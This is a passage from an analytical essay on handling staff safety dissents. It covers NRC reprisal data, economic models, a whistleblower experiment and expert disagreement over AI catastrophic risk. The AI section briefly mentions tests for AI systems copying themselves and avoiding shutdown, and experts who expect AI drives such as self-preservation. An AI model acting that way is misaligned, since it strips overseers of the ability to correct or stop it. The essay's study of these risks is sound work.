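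Much also depends on what counts as a repeat. Staff who fail to stop a draft have been able to file a DPO against the final version, as Ma did over NuScale. If the NRC now treats such a filing as a repeat, it will save work but deny a second hearing to a dissenter whose first adjudicator was wrong.

### Fear of filing

Staff may file few dissents because they expect to suffer for it. The NRC's Office of Enforcement studied this and circulated its findings within the agency in January 2018. The public version, in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), is partly redacted.

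Surveys of the whole staff provide fairly strong evidence, because response rates were typically near 80 per cent. In 2015, 77 per cent of NRC employees thought it was safe to speak up, up from 45 per cent in 1998, although most of the improvement had come by 2009. About 62 per cent said they would be willing to use the formal processes. About 15 per cent said they would not, and 82 per cent of those gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. One in five employees had heard of somebody in the past year who met a negative reaction after expressing a differing view.

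These percentages matter because so few dissents are filed. About 12 per cent of employees (15 per cent multiplied by 82 per cent) would not file because of fear, or some 360 people in a workforce of 3,000. If ten of them each kept a dissent to themselves every year, there would be as many unfiled dissents as filed ones.

The evidence from people who did file is much weaker. The Office of Enforcement surveyed dissenters whose cases had closed by the end of 2013, and later those whose cases closed between 2014 and 2016. The NRC removed the results and response rates from the public version, saying that the groups were so small that readers could identify people. Someone gave Lochbaum an unredacted page on the DPO surveys, and he worked out from the percentages that nine people had probably answered the first one. In the second, every result was 0 or 100 per cent, so only one person may have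 responded.

Every respondent to the second survey reported a negative consequence, but it is unclear how many there were. This result appears to be the source of POGO's statement, mentioned at the start, that every respondent in one survey had suffered for dissenting. If there was only one respondent, that statement should carry very little weight.

An earlier report from the Office of Enforcement contained figures nearly as bad. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters of the dissenters who took part said they received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, and only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. These are the dissenters' own accounts. The Inspector General had confirmed in 2010 that several employees'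 ratings fell after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not establish that filing caused the drop.

Formal complaints of reprisal are rarer still. The Office of Enforcement asked other offices and the union for reports of reprisal and found what appeared to be five in three years, but it couldn't rule out double counting. The office concluded in its study that the data did not prove reprisal was pervasive, and that the NRC knew little about how common it was. The NRC had never asked employees in its staff surveys whether they had experienced reprisal themselves. In its later *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, the NRC stressed that the study was not a consensus product, though the agency had decided to act on seven of its nine ideas.

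Lochbaum argues that the NRC has a "chilled work environment" by its own definition, which requires only that several employees perceive a risk of reprisal. He is right about the definition, but it covers both mild and severe cases, so meeting it doesn't show how many well-founded dissents the agency is missing.

Fear may also affect who files. Dissenters told the auditors in 2000 that people close to retirement were more willing to take the risk. One long-serving employee, who was not afraid for himself, had advised a newer colleague not to file because it would harm the colleague's career. Ma was also a veteran when he contested the NuScale building. An agency that hears mainly from veterans may receive well-informed dissents, but it will miss some problems that junior engineers notice in calculations no senior person has checked.

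Anonymity should reduce this problem, and by 2018 the NRC accepted anonymous DPOs, but filings stayed rare. Either fear explains only part of the low number, or staff doubt that anonymity would protect them. That doubt would be reasonable in a small specialism, where colleagues may recognise an argument they have heard in a meeting.

### What ten filings could mean

The NRC's record is evidence that a process can accept disputes that no written standard settles and still not be overwhelmed with filings, at least when filing takes effort and many people think it could damage their careers. It doesn't show what would happen if filing were easy and safe. Staff might then raise more well-founded concerns and more mistaken ones, and the adjudicator would need some way to tell them apart.

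The number of filings also doesn't show how many of the dissents are right. Imagine two agencies that each make 3,000 decisions and receive ten dissents a year. At the first, ten decisions are wrong. Staff contest eight of them and mistakenly contest two sound decisions, leaving two bad decisions unchallenged. At the second, 100 decisions are wrong, but most of the people who notice are afraid to file. Staff contest two of the bad decisions and eight sound ones, leaving 98 bad decisions unchallenged.

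Dissents at the second agency are worth reading even though managers reject four out of five, because a dissent raises the probability that a decision is wrong from about 3 per cent to 20 per cent. The managers' larger problem is the 98 bad decisions that nobody contested. They could estimate that number by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of uncontested decisions, but not by counting dissents.

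## Models and laboratory experiments on claims that cannot be checked

The NRC receives about ten formal dissents a year, from staff who have to put effort into filing and often fear the consequences. Economists have modeled how the quality of reports changes when filing becomes easy and safe, and a written technical standard is not necessary in their models. Reports become uninformative in these models when filers want something different from the adjudicator and lose nothing by being wrong. A written standard can prevent that, but so can other evidence or a penalty that falls mainly on false claims. In a laboratory experiment on whistleblowing, protection led to many more false reports, but recipients still investigated most reports.

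### Talk that costs nothing

The noise prediction is based on a model of what economists call cheap talk, published in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not and chooses a message to send. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message is free to send, the receiver can't verify it, and the two want somewhat different actions. Each understands the other's motives.

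Under these assumptions, the receiver can trust only rough reports from the sender. Suppose a reactor part has a danger score between 0 and 10, with every score equally likely, and only the engineer knows the score. The manager wants to delay the project by as many weeks as the score. The engineer is more cautious and always wants one week more. Each of them loses the square of the gap between the actual delay and the one they wanted. If the manager took her reports literally, she would report 5 when the score was 4. He would learn to subtract one, so she would add two, and soon he could learn nothing from her exact numbers.

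The engineer can still send a less precise message. She says "low" if the score is below 3 and "high" otherwise, and the manager delays by 1.5 weeks or 6.5 weeks, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a score of exactly 3 she wants a delay of four weeks, halfway between his two responses, so she gains nothing by misreporting. If she wants *b* extra weeks instead of one, the cutoff is 5 − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches 2.5, no cutoff works and the manager should ignore her.

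In this model, a gap between the two people's aims produces noise, but the absence of a code alone does not. Crawford and Sobel found that communication can be more informative when the two sides have more similar preferences. An engineer and a project manager both want to avoid an accident, even if they disagree about how much delay is worth accepting, so the engineer's warnings should carry some information even when the manager can't check them.

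Cheap talk can also fail because the manager ignores every message. The engineer then has no reason to choose her words carefully, so the manager is right to ignore them. Economists call this babbling. A dissent process could get stuck in this state even though both sides would prefer one that worked.

In the model, the sender knows more than the receiver, and the only question is whether she will be honest. This fits a hazard dispute badly, because the engineer who fears the cleaning fluid is honest but may be mistaken, and the two metallurgists who disagree with her are just as sincere. Experts who share the manager's aims have no motive to exaggerate, but the manager still has to work out which of them understands the chemistry.

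### Evidence that the sender can show

A second family of models makes the opposite assumption, that people can withhold information but can't lie about it. For example, the sender might hold a certificate or a test record, which she can show or withhold. The introduction to Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981.

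An inspector can learn a great deal from a shipyard's silence when the yard could have proved its claim. Suppose a yard has measured a weld and may choose whether to show the inspector the result. A yard with the thickest possible weld will show it, so the inspector concludes that a silent yard has a thinner one. The yard with the second-thickest weld then has a reason to show its result too, and the same reasoning continues down the scale until only a yard with the thinnest weld gains nothing by showing its result. This works only if the inspector knows that the yard has the measurement and draws the sceptical conclusion from silence, and if the yard can show the result with almost no expense or effort and cannot forge it. The US Navy applies a simpler version of this reasoning when it refuses to certify a submarine whose records are missing.

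This reasoning fails in the dispute about the cleaning fluid. If nobody has tested the alloy in the fluid, nobody is hiding a result, and the manager can't conclude anything from silence.

The NRC cases don't divide neatly into compliance disputes with verifiable evidence and hazard disputes that are cheap talk. No code covered Hopenfeld's claim about radioactive iodine, but his panel could check it against published data. Ma could show anyone the force on element 4942, but engineers still disagreed about what it meant for the wall. The disclosure models support the claim that an adjudicator needs something to check, which is weaker than saying she needs a written standard.

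### What a false claim costs

Most real communication falls between these extremes, because a false statement is possible but carries some risk. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2004) models a sender with two channels, only one of which penalizes misreporting. An engineer risks her reputation by signing a dissent but risks little by complaining over lunch, so the dissent should carry more information, even if the adjudicator can't determine who is right.

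A burden on dissenters improves the quality of dissents only if it is heavier for false claims than for true ones. Reprisal isn't reliably heavier for false claims, because a manager may resent a correct dissent more than a mistaken one, since the correct one embarrasses him. Fear of reprisal can therefore reduce the number of filings without making them more accurate.

Even a well-targeted penalty mostly deters people who are bluffing or have serious doubts. An engineer who is confident but wrong expects the panel to rule in her favor, so the threat of losing her reputation won't stop her.

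### When a rule is worth writing

If a written standard is only one way to make a claim checkable, an organisation has to decide when writing one is worth the effort. Kaplow (1992) analysed that choice for law in general in *Rules Versus Standards*. Legal scholars use these words differently from engineers. They call a loose command such as "provide adequate protection" a "standard", and an adjudicator decides what it requires after somebody has acted. A codified technical standard, such as a requirement for a 6-millimetre weld, is a "rule" in Kaplow's sense because its content is set before anyone acts.

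Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act. Suppose a committee needs 6,000 days of expert work to write a weld code. Settling a dispute takes 20 days with the code and 220 without it. The code pays for itself after

6,000 / (220 − 20) = 30 disputes.

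An industry that makes thousands of vessels should write the code, but it may be cheaper to have experts argue the matter once for a reactor wall that only one company wants to build.

On this account, a missing code may mean only that a question is new or rare. The adjudicator then does the work that a committee could have done in advance, and each case takes more effort. That supports the view that codes differ from expert judgement in degree rather than in kind. However, the account assumes that enough expert work will produce an answer. If no available test can show whether the alloy turns brittle, neither a committee nor a panel can find out, and any rule the committee wrote would apply a guess to every future case.

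### Protection and checking: a worked example

Most proposals to encourage dissent involve better protection. In *Whistleblowing*, a survey of law and economic research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) note that protection reduces the harm to people who come forward but may have side effects. The main worry is that it also encourages mistaken reports.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose staff have 1,000 safety concerns, of which one in ten is real. Protection raises the share of real concerns they file from 40 to 80 per cent, and the share of mistaken ones from 5 to 20 per cent. The organisation can then add a check against a written standard, which gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time for real and mistaken concerns alike.

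| | No protection | Protection | Protection and a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real concerns the adjudicator receives | 40 | 80 | 72 |
| Mistaken concerns the adjudicator receives | 45 | 180 | 18 |
| Chance that a dissent is right | 47% | 31% | 80% |
| Real concerns lost | 60 | 20 | 28 |

Protection makes dissents less reliable on average but cuts the number of lost concerns from 60 to 20. The additional dissents are still useful, since 40 of the 175 are real, or 23 per cent, more than twice the rate among concerns in general. An adjudicator with time to read every dissent is better off with protection, but one who can read only 85 may be worse off, because a random selection of 85 would contain about 26 real concerns instead of the 40 they would see without protection.

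The check has a large effect, but it doesn't have to be right 90 per cent of the time to be useful. If it were right only two times in three, the chance that a dissent is right would return to 47 per cent, and 53 real concerns would get through, compared with 40 before protection. An independent panel might be that accurate without a written standard. A check no better than a coin toss would leave the chance at 31 per cent and reject half the real concerns.

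A panel's accuracy is hard to measure. An organisation can test a gauge on welds of known thickness, but to test a panel on hazard disputes it needs past disputes with known answers, and those are scarce because the accidents in question are rare. The arithmetic also assumes that the check makes different mistakes from the dissenters. If the panel's members trained at the same schools as the dissenters and learned the same wrong theory, their agreement adds much less than the table indicates.

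### Reports that expose the reporter

The threat of reprisal can suppress information, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) showed in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*. In their model, an official who wants to stop an employee's misconduct relies on reports from a colleague that the official can't verify. The employee threatens to punish the colleague if the official intervenes. If the official intervenes only after a report, every intervention reveals that the colleague talked, so the threat works and the colleague stays quiet. In the later published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, they conclude that an official who is too responsive to reports shuts down communication.

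A regulator can make complaints harder for managers to detect by responding to them less predictably. Suppose it inspects 60 per cent of plants where somebody has complained and 20 per cent of the others. If staff complain at one plant in ten, the regulator inspects 6 per cent of all plants after a complaint and 18 per cent without one. A manager who sees inspectors arrive should then think there is only a one-in-four chance that somebody complained. The drawback is that the regulator makes some pointless inspections and ignores some complaints.

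Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that an official can use unverifiable reports alone to estimate limits on how much corruption there is, even if people have different motives for reporting. They advise getting people to complain first and then increasing enforcement without making each intervention more revealing. A safety agency could learn something from a rise in dissents about one reactor even if it couldn't settle any of them. But the model depends on hiding the reporter, and a formal dissenter usually signs her name and argues her case to the people she disagrees with.

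Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a person who may abuse several potential victims, and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. If the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains, victims' reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and abuse becomes common. Heavy punishment makes an abuser who has harmed one person less willing to harm another. It also gives each potential accuser a reason to report mainly when she expects others to report. Pei and Strulovici propose lighter punishment as one remedy.

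This result depends on a wrongdoer who adapts to the chance of being reported. Whether a steel alloy turns brittle doesn't depend on whether metallurgists are monitoring it. The model therefore applies better to a manager who conceals a test result than to an honest disagreement about chemistry, even when upholding the dissent would impose a heavy penalty by stopping a multibillion-dollar project.

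### Whose probability counts

None of these models explains why an adjudicator might give every dissenter a veto. A simple calculation does. Let *p* be the probability of harm if a project proceeds, *L* the loss that holding it would avert, and *C* the cost of the delay. Proceeding costs *pL* on average and holding costs *C*, so the adjudicator should hold if

*p* > *C* / *L*.

If a delay costs $10 million and an accident would cost $1 billion, the threshold for delaying is an accident probability of 0.01. A manager who puts the probability at 0.001 expects to lose $1 million by proceeding, so he proceeds. A dissenter who puts it at 0.2 expects to lose $200 million, so she delays. They can agree on the costs and the formula and still reach opposite decisions, and the outcome depends on whose estimate is used. AI experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ by at least as much as these two.

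Writing the threshold into a code would not settle the dispute. If a rule held every project with more than a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the manager would still be sure that the chance was lower, and the dissenter that it was higher. The NRC's criterion for meltdown frequency has the same weakness.

Now suppose the adjudicator can't tell which of them is right and gives the dissenter's estimate a weight *w*. She should hold if

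0.2*w* + 0.001(1 − *w*) > 0.01,

which is true whenever *w* is above about 4.5 per cent. She could be 95 per cent sure that the dissenter was wrong and still have to stop the project. This comes close to a veto, although the organisation has no rule that disputed work must stop and the adjudicator isn't afraid of blame. It follows from the size of the possible loss.

A dissenter who understands this has a reason to exaggerate. If she claims a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2, she needs a weight of only 1.8 per cent. An adjudicator who expects exaggeration will discount high numbers, so the cheap-talk model applies again. The dissenter can therefore end up with a veto if the adjudicator takes alarming estimates at face value, or her estimates can become uninformative if the adjudicator learns to ignore them.

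The threshold also depends on what the delay achieves. If a hold would prevent only half the expected harm, the averted loss falls to $500 million and the threshold doubles to 0.02. If the organisation has no plan to run a test or change the design during the hold, the delay may avert nothing. A dissenter who can't say what the delay is for has a weak case for it, even at a probability of 0.2.

### A laboratory test of protection

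Field data rarely show how many reports are false or how much wrongdoing goes unreported. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) created wrongdoing in a laboratory to observe both. The roughly 650 participants were nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, and they earned an average of €21 for a session of about 140 minutes.

Participants played 30 rounds in groups of four, and the computer formed new groups each round. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a fourth player who made no decisions but lost points if the employer chose "triangle" instead of "circle". The researchers used these labels to avoid words such as "illegal", but everyone knew that a fictitious law forbade triangle because it harmed the fourth player. Triangle earned the employer 50 points but brought a fine of 60 if the prosecutor caught it.

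The employee saw the choice and could ask the prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor knew only whether the employee had asked. An investigation always revealed the truth. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing for the round. Half the employees were less productive than a replacement would be, so their employers had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they had asked for an investigation.

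Some sessions had no protection. In others, an employee who filed a report kept the job whether or not the report was true. An earlier version of the paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), called this "belief-based" protection, because many real laws protect anyone with a reasonable belief that something is wrong. It contrasted this with "fact-based" protection, which applied only if an investigation confirmed the misbehaviour.

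Belief-based protection increased both true and false reports. When the employer had misbehaved, the share of less productive employees who reported it rose from 76 to 97 per cent, and the share of more productive ones from 64 to 89 per cent. When the employer had done nothing wrong, false reports rose from 23 to 81 per cent among the less productive, who needed the protection most, and from 14 to 38 per cent among the more productive. The share of all reports that were right fell from 71 per cent without protection to 58 per cent with it.

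Prosecutors responded by investigating 65 per cent of reports instead of 93 per cent. As a result, 38 per cent of misbehaviour went undetected, compared with 29 per cent without protection, even though employees reported more of it. Employers did not misbehave any less.

The prosecutor's payoffs set a threshold for investigating, like the one for holding a project. He lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer, 10 for investigating a guilty one and 20 for leaving a guilty one alone. If he cared only about his own points, he should have investigated when the chance of guilt was above two-thirds. The share of reported employers who were guilty was just above two-thirds without protection and below it with belief-based protection. But prosecutors kept investigating. Some may have cared about the fourth player, and Mechtenberg and colleagues calculated in 2017 that even moderate concern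 for that player's losses would justify investigating. Reports were still informative, since only about a fifth of employers had misbehaved when no report arrived.

Fact-based protection largely removed false reports, which fell to 19 per cent among less productive employees and 5 per cent among more productive ones, while 92 and 80 per cent respectively still reported real misbehaviour. Reports were right 76 per cent of the time, more often than without any protection. Prosecutors missed misbehaviour or investigated needlessly 23 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent under belief-based protection and 31 per cent with no protection.

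In 2017 the researchers took this as evidence that false claims had made prosecutors reluctant to investigate. They were less sure by 2020, after further sessions in which protection required a report and an investigation but no proof of guilt. Only 54 per cent of the reports in those sessions were right, yet prosecutors investigated 79 per cent of them, the same share as under fact-based protection. Prosecutors were also more willing to investigate when there was no protection than under fact-based protection, although reports were less accurate without protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may undervalue reports once they know that protection exists. If managers react the same way, they could ignore good dissents because of assumptions about the people who file them.

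### From fraud to hazards

Reporting fraud in this experiment was much simpler than contesting a hazard. The employee had seen the employer choose circle or triangle, so every false report was a lie, usually told to keep a job. Engineers who dispute a hazard are mostly sincere, and many have nothing to gain from being wrong. False reports rose from 23 to 81 per cent among people whose jobs depended on reporting, which shows how strongly people can respond to an incentive but doesn't predict how many engineers would file mistaken dissents if filing became safe.

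Some participants filed false reports even though they had little to gain. Of the 44 who played a more productive employee with an honest employer under belief-based protection, 10 always filed a false report and 16 never did. Those who always filed were more risk-averse on average, so they may have been trying to protect themselves against dismissal, even though it hardly ever happened. Engineers may have a similar motive if they file a dissent so they can show later that they warned somebody, and an adjudicator would have difficulty telling such dissents from serious ones.

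The researchers also removed much of what restrains people at work. Participants met new partners each round, so nobody could develop a reputation for false alarms, whereas engineers may work with the same colleagues for twenty years. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false claims in real workplaces, where a claim could hurt someone's future job prospects.

The prosecutor, however, had an easier task than any safety panel, because he could always learn the truth by giving up a few points. In an additional treatment in the 2017 version, which used fact-based protection, investigations found real misbehaviour only 70 per cent of the time. Employees reported about as much real misbehaviour as before, but false reports by the more productive employees rose from 5 to 17 per cent, and prosecutors' mistakes rose from 23 to 31 per cent. Fact-based protection therefore still worked when investigations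 were moderately unreliable, but these investigations never found an innocent employer guilty, whereas a safety panel can misjudge a hazard in either direction.

Fact-based protection would also fail in most hazard disputes because most launches with a small risk of disaster end safely, a feature the experiment could not capture. A rule that protected a dissenter only if the disaster happened would leave her exposed after nearly every correct warning. She needs protection based on whether her belief was reasonable, but that kind led to the most false reports in Hamburg. An organisation could reduce the problem by protecting dissenters whose reasoning passes a specialist's review, but it would have to accept some mistaken dissents.

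### Dissent that nobody rules on

Experiments on small groups suggest that a sincere dissenter can improve other people's thinking without winning, or even being right. The discussion so far leaves out this benefit because it treats a dissent as valuable only if the adjudicator can tell whether it is right. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied the effect by comparing sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against the majority.

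Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each saw arguments that appeared to come from other group members but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the supposed members agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. A third either agreed as well or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere and others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but both groups read the same arguments. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and noted which were the participant's own and which repeated someone else's. People who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

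*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it matters what a devil's advocate really believes. Some groups knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know. The researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and a sincere dissenter produced better results than any of the three devil's advocates. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that one person who challenges a majority frees others to think, even if that person is wrong. She added that people can't really argue with somebody who is pretending.

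The effect has also been found in working adults, not just students. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

Those experiments measured thoughts, solutions and reading habits, which are only steps towards a good decision. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues measured the decision itself. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, and gave each member different information, so that a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began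 in disagreement did better, even when no member had initially preferred the best candidate.

These results weaken the noise argument. Even if a manager can't tell whether the engineer is right about the cleaning fluid, her objection may prompt a colleague to remember an old test or question the temperature data. For this to happen, the organisation has to show the dissent to people who are still thinking about the problem. NASA does this by having the two sides write a joint statement of facts. Sending a memorandum straight to an executive for a decision probably helps less.

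They also raise doubts about artificial substitutes for sincere dissent. When nobody offered a minority opinion, leaders at Naval Reactors had to examine the issue critically themselves. That is sensible, but if Nemeth is right, it will stimulate less new thinking than an objection from an engineer who believes it, and an agency that frightens away sincere dissenters can't fully replace them by assigning somebody to disagree.

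We can learn much less from the experiments about whether a group would judge a rare hazard correctly. No participant had spent years on the disputed design or would lose a contract if the dissenter won, and the discussions were short. In the hiring task, the three members already had all the information they needed, whereas the cleaning-fluid dispute may depend on a test that nobody has run.

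## What AI experts dispute and what has been written down

AI safety has a dispute like the one over cleaning fluid, but on a much larger scale. People who have spent weeks considering each other's arguments still give estimates of the risk of catastrophe that differ more than a hundredfold. Since 2023, AI companies and legislators have written rules that an adjudicator could apply to a staff dissent. Most of these rules would help her check whether a company followed its own procedure, but few would help her decide whether a model is dangerous.

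### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, tried to narrow the disagreement among 22 people it had recruited for their strongly opposed views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion.

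Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism community had suggested them.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Some of that movement had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

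This is good evidence that argument alone doesn't settle the dispute, at least among people chosen for disagreeing. It doesn't show how far apart experts normally are. A larger survey in 2023 reached 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them answered a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5 per cent and their mean as 16.2 per cent. A mean three times the median suggests a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that the median was 5 per cent on most versions of the question and 10 per cent on one.

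Track records from an earlier tournament on long-term risks give an adjudicator little basis for choosing a side. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the tournament, and by mid-2025 it could check their answers to 38 near-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally well overall. Even if one group had clearly done better over those three years, it could still be wrong about the rest of the century.

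### Agreement about machines, disagreement about danger

The two camps of 2023 mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. Their disagreements, most of them about hazard, were over how soon AI would go far beyond that level, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

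FRI's more recent panel of experts and superforecasters also shows broad agreement about capability. In April and May 2026, FRI asked when most panelists would accept that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Its demanding definition required an AI system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave a median probability of 80 per cent that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047. The experts were far from certain of the date, giving a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065.

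The panel had also converged on how much AI would change society by 2040, measured on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Of these respondents, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

Researchers can also check forecasts of capability soon after they are made, which they can't do with a forecast of extinction by 2100. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

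### Evidence that would change minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of opponents stood 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer should narrow that gap by roughly 5 per cent on average, to about 21.5 points.

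For at least half the people in each group, some question was worth at least 5 to 10 per cent as much as being told by an oracle whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent and the chance of some reassuring event at 20 per cent. If the event happened, she would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and if it didn't she would raise it to 29.7 per cent. The figures are consistent, since

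0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

She has named something that would change her mind a great deal, but she doesn't expect it to happen. A sceptic at 1 per cent might have a question whose answer would move him to 3.4 or 0.4 per cent, neither of which is close to her figure.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. They generally distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see the danger demonstrated. An adjudicator who could run only one experiment might therefore persuade only one side, though tests for dangerous capabilities mattered to both.

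### Do the sceptics just need to read more?

If experts disagreed only because some didn't know the safety research, a company could resolve the disagreement by having them read it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers about their beliefs and their familiarity with that research. Their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can control, tended to think that talk of catastrophe was overstated, and more often agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs". The other expected advanced AI systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

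The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on a five-point scale of agreement with the remark about turning AIs off.

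Field thinks that unfamiliarity influences how people assess the risk. But doubt about the risk could instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The survey can't separate these explanations, and its sample is weak because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme. The most concerned respondents, in turn, were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

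The 2023 exercise is evidence against ignorance being the main cause of the disagreement. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, yet the sceptics hardly changed their views. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

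Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had worked with their intellectual opponents. Asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34 per cent said somebody had, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Many said they had at least learned when each side's theory held.

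### What the numbers measure

Some apparent disagreements about likelihood are about what to count. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's reasons anonymously and could revise their ratings. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10 per cent.

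These figures are far higher than the superforecasters' 0.12 per cent and cover a much shorter period, but the same person could consistently give both answers. This survey counts either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the examples of catastrophe on their scale may not be equally bad, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. They describe the results as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies.

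Rosenberg and colleagues saw the same effect when they widened their own definition to cover the next thousand years, instead of the period to 2100, and to include a large fall in population or very low human well-being. The median estimates were then 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics, whereas under the narrower definition they had differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Any written rule about "catastrophic risk" therefore has to specify the event and the period before two experts can properly disagree about it.

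Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers answered an open question about what worried them most. The centre concluded that existential threats were not their main concern. This is consistent with the median of 5 per cent, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

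A deeper objection is that one number can't represent what an expert doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two are blank, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6. Rolling the die repeatedly would narrow that range, but nobody can repeat this century to measure AI risk. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly of this kind, and recommends reporting the lower figure ("belief") and the upper one ("plausibility") separately.

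That would help an adjudicator see whether two experts hold incompatible views or have made different guesses about the same unknown. She would still need another way to decide whether to act on the lower or upper figure.

### How much risk is acceptable

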